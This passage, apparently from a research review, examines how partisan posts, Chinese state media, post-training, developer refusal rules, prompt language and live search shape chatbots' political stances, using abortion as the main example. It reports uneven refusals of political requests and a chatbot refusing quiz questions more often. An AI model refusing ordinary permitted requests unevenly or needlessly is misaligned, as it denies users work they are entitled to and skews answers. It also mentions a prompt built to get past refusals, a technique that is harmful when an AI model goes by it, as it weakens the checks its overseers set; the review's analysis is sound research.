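After training on partisan tweets, all of the models' sentences were less likely to be positive, including those about "we". The solidarity ratio rose because sentences about "they" lost more of their positivity.

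To see which sentences caused the change, Hu and colleagues picked out sentences in the tweets containing words such as "we" or "they" and scored their sentiment with a dictionary-based tool. They then removed half or all of the warm "we" sentences, the hostile "they" sentences or both, and trained the smallest GPT-2 again on each edited version.

| Sentences removed before training | Result |
|---|---|
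| None | Both biases rose sharply, especially with Republicans' tweets |
| Half of the warm or half of the hostile sentences | Biases slightly lower than with the full data |
| All of the warm or all of the hostile sentences | Biases lower again |
| All of both kinds | Biases close to or below those of the original GPT-2, with solidarity almost gone |

Removing half of these sentences had little effect, which suggests that a model can learn the pattern from far fewer examples than the full set. A filter that removed half of the hostile posts from a corpus might therefore leave most of the hostility in the model.

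No single kind of sentence explains the whole effect. In their 2023 preprint, Hu and colleagues removed from the Republican tweets every "they" sentence that their dictionary marked as hostile. Training on the remaining tweets still made the model's "They are" sentences slightly more negative. The dictionary may have missed some hostility, such as sarcasm, or the model may have picked up a negative tone from the other tweets.

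The removed sentences closely resemble the test, since both consist of positive statements about "we" and negative statements about "they". The experiment is good evidence that models learn this hostility directly from hostile sentences, but much weaker evidence about stance, which Hu and colleagues didn't measure. A model trained on anti-abortion tweets with the insults removed might still write that abortion should be illegal, only more politely, and one trained on abortion-rights tweets might likewise still write that it should be legal.

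Filtering out hostile text would also change the mix of arguments. It might, for example, remove a large share of the tweets about exceptions to abortion bans, which were the angriest on both sides. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that reducing bias could conflict with representing different viewpoints fairly.

### State media in the training data

The most complete study of how partisan text affects a chatbot's answers concerns Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for state media text in a training corpus, trained a model on it, and then checked whether commercial chatbots' answers were consistent with this influence.

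Researchers started with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They compared these with almost 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus made from Common Crawl. They counted a document as a match if it shared so many five-word sequences with a state article that one was probably copied from the other, or both from a common source.

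About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a blocklist of official sites would have missed most of the state's wording.

State media is also common in other languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 118 million state media articles, found that such articles make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. However, its definition of state media is broader and includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets such as Russia's RT.

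Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of GPT or Claude in this way, so Waight and colleagues tested what the models had memorised. They gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. This rate was at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web, so the models had probably been trained on state media text.

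### Training Llama on scripted news

For the causal test, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13b, an open model trained on very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, and ordinary web pages from CulturaX. They saved a version of the model after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave each version the same post-training on English instructions. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each version's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the Chinese government than those of a Llama given only the post-training.

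If the extra text had no effect, each version would win about half of these comparisons. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model won almost 80% of them when asked in Chinese. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but less so.

One example question was whether China is an autocracy. The original model and the version trained on ordinary web pages both said it is. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. The version trained on unscripted state news denied that China was an autocracy but described its system as a hybrid.

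Unscripted news covers the same kinds of events in the same language as the scripted articles, so comparing the two shows that something about the scripted articles themselves affected the model. The scripted articles repeat set phrases, which are easy for a model to learn, but they may also praise the government more strongly. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

The effect was strongest in Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which both share some characters with Chinese and therefore some of the units that models read and write. The researchers used this pattern to look for the same influence in commercial models. If those models had learned from Chinese state media, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

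Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China without knowing which language each question had been in. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The same gap appeared when language models judged answers from GPT-4o and two Claude models, and with questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party.

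The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, the models' answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the government than their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, the answers differed little between the two languages, or were slightly more critical in the national language.

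These language comparisons are correlational, and Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive alone. People writing in Chinese may be more favourable to China for reasons other than state scripts, and the training experiment supports that possibility, since ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama's answers more favourable. But the language comparisons are much more convincing alongside the training experiment, which the researchers repeated on Llama 3.1. Their project website, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, adds tests of newer commercial models.

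The size of the training effect is harder to generalise to those models, because a few thousand articles were a large addition to the little Chinese text Llama 2 had seen, and they came late in its training. Waight and colleagues note both facts and present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism.

### How social media differs from state media

The same mechanism should apply to social media, because a model learns from posts the same way it learns from news articles, though the effect may not be the same size. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a large amount of text on a subject, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training text and is used mainly in one country.

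American arguments about abortion meet these conditions only partly. There is plenty of text, and both camps use slogans that a model can easily learn. But some people repeat a slogan without agreeing with it, as the tweets mocking "my body, my choice" show. Most training corpora also contain more English than any other language, so one camp's abortion posts compete with the other camp's posts and with medical pages, court rulings and news from many countries.

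The Chinese state can censor criticism as well as publish its own account, which leaves fewer replies to that account in a model's training data. Neither side of the abortion debate can censor the other across the web. A single forum can come closer if its moderators or users' votes remove dissent, and a model trained heavily on that forum would learn from a more one-sided argument.

Coordinated campaigns resemble state media more closely than spontaneous posts do. An advocacy group can write a standard text and have supporters paste it into comment sections, blogs and local news sites. Deduplication that compares whole documents would leave these copies in place. Waight and colleagues did not test advocacy groups, but they found signs that health authorities' vaccine schedules influence models' answers, which suggests that an institution can have this influence without controlling the press.

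The comparison across languages wouldn't work well for American social media, since both sides write mainly in English. It might work better for a debate in a language with few speakers and little online text, where a handful of active forums could provide much of what a model learns about the subject.

### Experiments that vary the amount of text

Most of these experiments compare a model before and after training on partisan text. Varying the share of partisan text would show how much it takes to change the answers. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this with tweets, though not partisan ones, in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. They continued pretraining four models on mixtures of "junk" and control tweets. In their main comparison, junk tweets were short and very popular, while control tweets were long and had no likes, replies or reposts. They then instruction-tuned each model again.

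The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3 8B. Higher scores are better for reasoning and worse for the other two measures. The psychopathy score comes from a multiple-choice personality test, so it measures which answers the model selects and isn't a diagnosis.

| Share of junk tweets | Reasoning | Compliance with harmful requests | Psychopathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.2 | 61.4 | 2.2 |
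| 0% | 72.1 | 68.0 | 39.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 68.6 | 39.3 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 89.0 | 29.4 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 88.8 | 75.7 |

Reasoning got worse with each increase in the share of junk text in the training data, but the other measures didn't change steadily. Compliance with harmful requests barely changed between 0% and 20% junk, but was much higher at 50% and stayed at about that level as the share increased further. If political stance responded the same way, a single experiment with a large share of partisan text would be a poor guide to the effect of a small share.

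The copy in the 0% row trained on no junk tweets, yet its psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7. The control tweets or the repeated post-training must have caused that rise. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed the whole increase from 2.2 to 75.7 to the junk tweets, when the difference between the two groups of tweets accounts for only about half of it. An experiment with partisan posts needs a similar copy trained on non-partisan posts from the same platform.

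In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in a setting closer to ordinary conversation. Simulated users argued with a model about the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, and judge models recorded whether it accepted each argument. The models accepted left-leaning users' arguments more often than right-leaning users', even when both defended the same position. Both users might oppose a tax rise, for example, the left-leaning one because it burdens workers and the right-leaning one because it expands the state.

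The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3 models on 52,304 articles that appear in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. One copy got the Wikipedia versions and the other got the Grokipedia versions. Training on Grokipedia reversed the pattern, making the model more receptive to right-leaning users. Both encyclopedias covered the same subjects, so differences in topic can't explain the result. The result also shows that fairly calm, encyclopedic text, without the insults found in partisan tweets, can change a recent model's political behaviour.

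This experiment compared two sources of text, neither of them social media, and did not test different amounts of text. One of the 62 statements concerns abortion, but the reversal is a result for the whole set. None of these recent experiments varies the share of partisan posts and measures a model's stance on abortion. The one direct test on abortion tweets used a model from 2023.

In a better test, researchers would mix abortion posts from each side into an ordinary corpus in several small proportions, with neutral posts as a control, and train otherwise identical models on the mixtures. They would then give each model the same post-training and ask it about abortion without naming a side. They would also need to score framing separately from stance, because a few thousand posts might change a model's vocabulary long before they changed its answer on whether abortion should be legal.

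## How later training, language and developer instructions change the stance

A base model that has learned one side's arguments still goes through post-training before the public can chat with it. Post-training can weaken a stance, strengthen it, or leave it in place but stop the model from stating it. Researchers try to tell these effects apart by testing a model before and after post-training. When a developer keeps the base model private, researchers can compare the finished model's answers in different languages.

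### Example answers and preference ratings

Post-training usually starts by training the model on example answers, which can change its stance very quickly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on two public sets of example answers. They tested the models at intervals on 550 questions covering 11 topics, including abortion, and used GPT-4o to label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

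One set, WildChat, consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5. After training on it, the smaller Llama model gave neutral answers on immigration 38 percentage points more often, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. After training on the other set, Alpaca, its neutral answers barely increased and its supportive ones rose by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because GPT-3.5 itself tended to answer neutrally. If so, the Llama model picked up its neutrality from OpenAI's post-training, not from its own pretraining data.

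The next stage, training on preferences between answers, changed much less. The table shows how three common methods using a standard set of preference ratings changed the answers on abortion. The last column shows the change in the stance score, which is support minus opposition.

| Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
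| DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.11 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) made the model less neutral but pushed it about equally in both directions, so the stance score hardly moved. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually express similar values, which provides little signal for changing the model's stance. When they built pairs of answers that differed in values, preference training could reshape the stance. A developer could therefore use ratings to shift a chatbot's stance on abortion, but would probably have to choose the pairs for that purpose.

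Ratings often influence a chatbot through a reward model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven public reward models score the possible answers to 493 survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The scores were closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education, which is surprising if raters are the source of chatbots' left lean. But a reward model that scored every option about the same would also appear closest to the most evenly divided groups. Elle did not train chatbots with these reward models, so their effect on a finished chatbot's answers is unknown.

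### The same models before and after post-training

The finished versions of several models chose the Democrat, Joe Biden, over Donald Trump more often than their base versions did. In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) asked each model to make this choice 100 times, using a prompt designed to get past refusals.

| Model | Votes for Biden, base model | Votes for Biden, after post-training |
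|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85 | 100 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 47 | 100 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 100 | 100 |

The base version of Llama chose Trump only when his name came first, so those 15 votes may reflect the order of the names. Mixtral's near-even split could mean that the base model had no preference, or that it answered at random because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions. Some of the increase may therefore come from the finished models answering more consistently rather than leaning more strongly.

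Potter and colleagues also asked about the candidates' policies on 45 topics and scored how positive the wording of the answers was. On neutral questions, the gap in Biden's favour grew from 0.127 in the base models to 0.184 after post-training. A rule against taking sides can also favour one side if models apply it unevenly. Across 18 post-trained models, 35.6% of requests for the negative effects of Biden's policies were refused, compared with 16.9% for Trump's. For positive effects, the models refused 15.8% of requests about Biden's policies and 21.0% about Trump's.

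*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), a newer comparison, found that post-training made models more neutral. The researchers asked models whether they supported or opposed posts on X by politicians from 23 countries. After post-training, neutral answers rose from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma 3 12B, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen 2.5 14B. When the researchers excluded neutral and unsure answers, the post-trained models were at least as consistent across different wordings as the base models.

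Most of the finished models still favoured Democrats' posts over Republicans'. Osman and colleagues did not report whether this preference was stronger or weaker than in the base versions, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier result. Tone may also explain part of the preference. The two models whose positions the study describes in detail both opposed partisan attacks, so they would support fewer posts from whichever party's sample contained more attacks.

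### Partisan knowledge behind a neutral answer

A model that gives neutral answers can still have the ability to write partisan ones. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. Before post-training, the base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". After post-training, the model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and began listing arguments for each side. The base model didn't always lean left. It wrote that Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, would "be a disaster for the American people".

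Tam then looked inside the model. In earlier work, a simple classifier had used the finished model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it reads, to tell Democrats' tweets from Republicans'. Given one tweet from each party, it ranked the two correctly 93.5% of the time. The finished model had therefore kept detailed knowledge of how the parties write. A model can have this knowledge without having a stance, since any model that understands American politics should be able to tell the parties apart.

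The more revealing test pushed the models' internal activity towards one party's rhetoric while they wrote. When pushed towards progressive advocacy, the base model's answer on abortion criticised a ban on federal funding because of how it affected poor people and people of color. The finished model's answer, under the same conditions, still called the issue "highly debated and complex". Tam concludes that post-training had disconnected the partisan material from the model's writing without deleting it. But it hadn't disconnected the material completely, since in the earlier work, pushing along the main dividing line between the parties had reversed some of the finished model's stances.

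Tam reports that the push changed the internal partisan score equally in both models, and takes this as a sign that the structure survived. But adding a fixed amount to a score raises it by that amount in any model, so this result is weak evidence for that. The study also covers a single small model, and Tam judged the answers neutral without having readers rate their framing.

Tam suggests that forced-choice tests produce much of the left lean found in other studies. They can't be the whole explanation, because Americans in both parties also saw a left slant in chatbots' open-ended answers.

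### The same question in Polish and Swedish

OpenAI hasn't released the base version of GPT-4, so researchers can't test it. Walker and Timoneda (2025), in *Is ChatGPT conservative or liberal?*, compared languages instead. Most Polish text comes from Poland and most Swedish text from Sweden, so they argue that a difference between languages within one model points to the training data. A difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within one language would point to what they call filtering, mainly the post-training that OpenAI applied more heavily to GPT-4.

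Public opinion on abortion differs sharply between Poland and Sweden. In a Pew survey of ten European countries, cited by Notes from Poland (2025), Poland had the highest share of people who wanted abortion to be illegal (36%) and Sweden the lowest (4%).

Walker and Timoneda had each model complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times in each language. Coders marked each completion as liberal (supportive of abortion rights) or not liberal. "In charge of her own body" counted as liberal, while "guilty of murder" and neutral statements did not.

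| Language | Liberal completions, GPT-3.5 | Liberal completions, GPT-4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 109 (21.8%) | 161 (32.2%) | +10.4 points |
| Swedish | 147 (29.4%) | 213 (42.6%) | +13.2 points |
| English | 129 (25.8%) | 448 (89.6%) | +63.8 points |

Both models gave more liberal completions in Swedish than in Polish. The gap for GPT-3.5 was 7.6 points, with a range of about 2 to 13 from sampling error alone. English came between the two, as Walker and Timoneda expected, but its differences from each were too small to be strong evidence for that order.

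The paper's own percentages are higher than those in the table. It gives GPT-3.5 a 43.4% probability of a liberal completion in Polish and 53.4% in Swedish. These figures come from a statistical model that works in log-odds, and they seem to leave out its intercept, the baseline that applies to every language. An earlier version of the paper, *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation* (2024), prints the coefficients. For GPT-3.5 in Swedish:

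log-odds = −1.011 + 0.424 − 0.287 = −0.874

probability = 1 / (1 + e^0.874) = 0.294

This matches the 29.4% in the table. Without the intercept of −1.011, the same calculation gives 53.4%. The paper and Notes from Poland report that GPT-3.5 gave 23% more liberal completions in Swedish than in Polish. The corrected figure is 35%, so Swedish is still the more liberal of the two.

Walker and Timoneda ran a similar test on Catalan independence, which has much more support among Catalan speakers than in Spain as a whole. GPT-3.5 opposed independence in 64 of 500 completions in Catalan and 169 of 500 in Spanish. GPT-4 opposed it in 14 of 500 in Catalan and 84 of 500 in Spanish. This comparison is cleaner in one respect, because Catalonia and the rest of Spain share a national government and much of the same news. However, many of GPT-4's completions were repeats (276 in Catalan and 357 in Spanish),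 so the 500 answers in each language contain less information than 500 distinct answers would.

### Other explanations for the language gap

Polish and Swedish texts differ for reasons besides their writers' politics. Poland has some of the strictest abortion laws in Europe, so even neutral Polish writing about abortion probably mentions crimes and courts more often than Swedish writing does. A model may also have been trained on a different mix of news, forums and religious sites in each language.

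The prompts weren't equivalent either. The Polish one uses *dokonała*, a past-tense verb that can mean "committed" and often appears with words for crimes. The Swedish one uses the ordinary present-tense verb *gör* ("does") and ends with an extra *det* ("it" or "that"), which changes how the sentence can continue. Testing several translations of each prompt would have shown how much the wording mattered.

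In another task, the models labelled 377 tweets by members of the US Congress, translated into Swedish and Polish, as left-wing, right-wing or unbiased. Both models called more tweets left-leaning in Swedish than in Polish. But the Swedish prompt listed the left-wing labels first and the Polish prompt listed the right-wing ones first, and this difference alone could produce a gap. How a model labels someone else's tweet is also weak evidence of its own stance.

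Prompt language made a difference in a wider set of disputes as well. In the study by Alali and colleagues, seven models answered questions in translation as well as in English, on subjects such as the Aegean islands and Kashmir. Changing the language altered the models' stances more often than any other change to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Changes of stance, seven models |
|---|---|
| Different language | 30 |
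| Added argument for the opposite side | 27 |
| Added arguments for both sides | 25 |
| Reversed question | 15 |

The lead is narrow, and the counts aren't directly comparable. The researchers translated only 18 of the 24 issues, which makes 30 changes a stronger result. But seven of those issues involved two languages, and a change in either counted, which gave them an extra chance to register one. On these seven issues, the models' stances reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. For instance, GPT-4o-mini favoured Greece on the Aegean islands when asked in Greek, but Turkey when asked in Turkish.

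Alali and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining data shapes the stance. That reading is reasonable when a model's answers favour the speakers of whichever language it is using, but none of the issues they studied was abortion. The evidence from Chinese state media is stronger because Waight and colleagues also trained a model on the text, and its answers changed.

### What changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

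Walker and Timoneda write that the jump in liberal completions on abortion from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 "can only be attributed to OpenAI's filtering methods". Their data don't rule out other causes. GPT-4 is a larger model with different training data, and GPT-3.5 had already been through some post-training, so the two models aren't a base model and its finished version.

Walker and Timoneda report that GPT-3.5's training text ended in September 2021 and GPT-4's in April 2023, so only GPT-4 could have learned from the arguments over the *Dobbs* abortion ruling, most of which were in English. The much larger jump in English fits their view that OpenAI concentrated its filtering on English, but a change in the English training text could also explain it.

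Even if post-training caused the jump, it may not have changed the model's stance on abortion law. The prompt has the model describe a woman, and a rule against insulting people would remove completions such as "murderer" and "a monster", which GPT-3.5 often gave in Polish. A model could follow that rule and still present both sides when asked whether abortion should be legal.

The coding grouped neutral completions with pro-independence ones on Catalonia, but with anti-abortion ones on abortion. A model that became more neutral would therefore look more favourable to independence and less liberal on abortion. Greater neutrality could explain GPT-4's apparent shift towards Catalan independence, but not its shift towards more liberal answers on abortion.

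### Refusal rules and neutrality policies

Developers also decide which political questions a chatbot should answer. According to *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* (2023), OpenAI said in February 2023 that the workers who fine-tune ChatGPT train it to refuse to give opinions on controversial political questions. A rule like this can bring a chatbot's stance score close to zero without changing what the model learned from its training data.

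The rules differ between developers and can change from one version to the next. Brookings gave two political quizzes to seven chatbots in autumn 2025 and repeated the request up to five times if a chatbot didn't answer. Google's Gemini kept refusing. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 usually chose an answer and always added context about the debate, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, released during the testing period, refused much more often. When it did choose, it sometimes said the choice was arbitrary. Most of the other chatbots answered after one or two reminders.

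Nearly all the chatbots were more careful about the parties themselves. When asked to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, they gave both 50 or declined. Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, was the exception and gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each developed tests of political bias. Brookings objects that outsiders can't tell how the companies built these tests, whether both measure the same thing or whether anyone independent has checked them. OpenAI, for example, described a 500-prompt test but gave no way to reproduce it. A developer's claim that its chatbot is even-handed is hard to assess without the questions and scoring rules.

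Brookings also recommends recruiting raters with a wider range of political views. The results from Bhatia and colleagues suggest that this would do little by itself, because raters can't express a political preference if both answers in a pair take the same position.

### Political pressure and Grok

Conservatives complain that mainstream chatbots lean left, and most measurements support them. Brookings agrees and adds that the skew has sometimes been deliberate. Gemini drew anger early on by generating historically inaccurate images of people such as the US Founding Fathers, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias.

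In 2025 the Trump administration issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which seeks to limit federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't restrict what companies may offer the public, but a company that wants government contracts may prefer to adjust one model for all its users.

Critics have the opposite worry, that this pressure will push chatbots to the right in the name of neutrality. The order's examples of ideological bias include "unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism", all ideas associated with the left. Critics also point to technology executives' efforts to win favour with the administration. If a company removed one side's concepts and called the result neutral, that side's users would have the same grievance conservatives have now.

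So far there is little sign that the order has changed mainstream chatbots' answers. Brookings found no meaningful shift to the right among them in autumn 2025, and the Washington Post found in June 2026 that most still leaned left. Neither test could detect a change that a company made only for its government customers.

Grok moved to the right, and its owner's intervention is well documented. In July 2025 it named "misinformation and disinformation" as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Elon Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning, and the next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates" instead. Brookings also cites a New York Times analysis in which Grok's answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions between May and July, especially on government and the economy.

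Brookings thinks fine-tuning was the most likely cause of Grok's shift, but an overnight change is easier to explain as an edit to the system prompt, which requires no retraining. Either way, Grok's pretraining data can't explain such a sudden change. Grok moved right on the Political Compass Test after the intervention, but its answers to a Pew quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal", so it didn't become uniformly conservative.

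Arya shows that a developer can shift a chatbot's stance much further. It scored as the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both quizzes, although its answers to 42.5% of the questions varied when Brookings repeated them.

### Working back from the answer to the training data

A finished chatbot's stance is therefore weak evidence of what was in its pretraining data. A chatbot that supports abortion rights may have learned to do so from web pages, from example answers written by another chatbot, or from a rule about describing people respectfully. If a chatbot sets out both sides, its base model may still have written one-sided advocacy, as Llama's did.

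Pretraining still matters, because most of the base models in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* already leaned the same way as their training text. The best way to look for pretraining's influence is to test the base model directly, which outsiders can do only if the developer releases it.

With a closed model such as GPT-4, a difference in stance between languages is better evidence of the training text's influence than the stance in any one language, because a general instruction to be neutral should affect every language in a similar way. But a difference between Polish and Swedish answers on abortion can be traced at most to the text in each language as a whole, not to social media posts, newspapers or church websites in particular.

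## How live search selects posts and partisan pages

A post or campaign page that wasn't in a model's training data can still affect an answer if the chatbot finds it in a live search. Each step, from deciding whether to search to choosing which pages to cite, can favour one side of a dispute.

Suppose two people want to know how safe abortion pills are. One asks "How safe is medication abortion?" and the other asks "How dangerous is chemical abortion?" Both terms mean the same thing, but "medication abortion" is the usual medical term, while "chemical abortion" is used mostly by abortion opponents.

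### From the question to a list of pages

The chatbot may answer without searching. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models gave in March and April 2025. The logs showed no website visits for 15.6% of them. The share was 34% for Google's Gemini and 24% for GPT-4o. If this happens with an abortion question, the answer depends on what the model learned in training, and its account of the law may be out of date.

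Wording can affect this first step. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 55,393 trending searches in which the user's phrasing strongly affected whether Google showed an AI Overview, the AI summary above its results. One of the two people asking about abortion pills might therefore get a summary while the other gets only links.

If the chatbot searches, it might rewrite both questions as "medication abortion complication rate", which would remove most of the difference between them. A more literal rewrite would keep "dangerous" and "chemical abortion", and many pages that use those words come from anti-abortion groups. Modern search engines match meaning as well as exact words, so the results for the two questions would probably overlap, but their order could differ.

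People may also put more of their own views into chatbot questions than into ordinary web searches. In an experiment in *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), users of chatbot-style search scored about 15% on a measure of how much their queries sought to confirm their existing views, compared with 1.5% for users of a conventional search engine.

Loaded words can also change an answer without changing the search results. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that contested terms in a question shifted models' stances, and that politically slanted premises shifted them further. So if the two abortion answers differ, the retrieved pages may not be the cause. To check, a researcher would need to ask both questions with search on and again with it off, then compare how much the answers differ in each case.

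The query can find only pages in the search service's index. Reddit allows Google's crawler, blocks most others and licenses its posts to OpenAI, so the same query may return Reddit threads in one chatbot and none in another. Content rules also exclude pages. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026) searched Google for the titles of 500 adult-content Reddit posts. AI Overviews appeared for 190 of them, but none cited any adult Reddit content. AI Overviews could likewise omit a frank account of an abortion if it were posted in a community marked as adult.

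Major news outlets can be missing too. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that none of 287 answers from an Icelandic service that searched the web cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source. If a local newspaper's report on a new abortion law is missing in this way, the best remaining match may be an advocacy group's account. Researchers call a subject with little authoritative information a "data void". *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) warns that people trying to manipulate chatbots target such subjects.

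### Popularity and recency in the ranking

Search engines don't publish their ranking formulas, but researchers can test which pages tend to come up. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) tested Reddit Answers, an AI search tool that draws only on Reddit. They based each of 10,000 queries on a real post from one of 20 communities, so they could check whether the tool found that post. They ran each query three times.

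Popular posts were easier to find. In large communities, the odds that the tool found the original post rose by 24% with each roughly 2.7-fold increase in the post's score. At that rate, if a post with 50 points had a 36% chance of being found, the average for large communities, a post with 500 points would have about a 48% chance.

Within a thread, the tool favoured comments that were already prominent and replied directly to the original post. It also favoured formal and directive language over personal experience. In a thread about abortion pills, a comment beginning "you should see a doctor if..." might be more likely to be used in the answer than one beginning "when I took them...".

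These are correlations, and high-scoring posts may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure. The communities dealt with money, health, law and relationships, not politics. On political subjects, favouring high scores would tend to favour each community's majority view, as it can when developers use votes to filter training data. For queries from smaller communities, about two-thirds of the retrieved posts came from larger ones.

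Search engines often rank new pages higher for subjects in the news, which can help either side. On the day of a court ruling, the newest pages may be posts and campaign statements, because careful legal analysis takes longer. An old page can also stay near the top after the law has changed, and the chatbot may not take its date into account.

### From a search result to a citation

Search results usually show a snippet of each page, and the model can answer from these snippets without opening any page. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested this with 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened no page in 53.6% of its searches. When asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, it ran one search, got 18 results, opened none and answered yes, although Chriss's successor had taken over five months earlier.

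The researchers then gave seven model set-ups identical search results. Answers based only on snippets were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. Harder questions could explain some of that gap, but a further test suggests that access to the full page matters. One model, Gemma 4 31B, endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers put the page in its input.

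A snippet might mention that a state has passed an abortion ban but omit that a court has blocked it or that it has exceptions. Snippets may also suit campaign pages, which tend to state their conclusion in the title or first line. Walters and colleagues warn that a model may repeat misleading text from a snippet without opening the page.

The chatbot then cites some of what it found. Strauss and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar models typically visited ten relevant pages per answer and left about five uncited. They couldn't measure this gap properly for GPT-4o because OpenAI's logs seem to list little beyond the cited pages.

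A chatbot can cite a page that contradicts its answer. When Walters and colleagues asked for a source and the model gave an outdated answer, 27 of the 33 citations for the claim led to pages that contradicted it. When the answer was up to date, 6 of 694 citations did.

### How often chatbots cite Reddit

Most published figures on how often AI products cite Reddit come from companies that help brands appear in AI answers. Profound analysed more than a billion citations across ten AI products in September and October 2025 and found that Reddit was the second most cited site, behind YouTube, according to Axios. Promptwatch, another of these companies, recorded a sudden fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit the following summer, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations*. Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) had found a similar fall a year earlier.

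| Company | Period | Product | Reddit's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | Early August 2025 | ChatGPT | About 60% | Answers |
| Semrush | Mid-September 2025 | ChatGPT | About 10% | Answers |
| Profound | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT | 1.2% | Citations |
| Profound | September–October 2025 | Google AI Overviews | 2.3% | Citations |
| Profound | September–October 2025 | Perplexity | 6.3% | Citations |
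| Promptwatch | 18 July–7 August 2026 | ChatGPT | 3.83% | Citations |
| Promptwatch | Mid-August 2026 | ChatGPT | 0.52% | Citations |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether Reddit's share is measured by answers or by citations. If every answer has eight links and one answer in ten includes a single link to Reddit, Reddit appears in 10% of answers but makes up only 1.25% of citations. That difference would reconcile Semrush's figure for mid-September 2025 with Profound's.

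Profound and Semrush still differ on the size of the earlier fall in Reddit's share. Profound put the share on ChatGPT at 1.8% in June 2025, and its figures show a fall of about a third, while Semrush's show a fall of more than four-fifths. Profound's comparison starts in June and Semrush's in August, so Profound's figures could have missed a summer peak. The companies also use different sets of questions.

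Nobody outside OpenAI knows why either fall happened. Some search specialists linked the 2025 fall to a change in how many Google results other software could fetch at once. Sergei Rogulin of Semrush doubts that this was the main cause and thinks OpenAI was trying to avoid relying too much on a few sites. Promptwatch suspects that the 2026 fall came from a change in how ChatGPT selects sources, but says "a data-collection issue cannot be ruled out". Reddit's citations fell much less in Google's products over the same period, by 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

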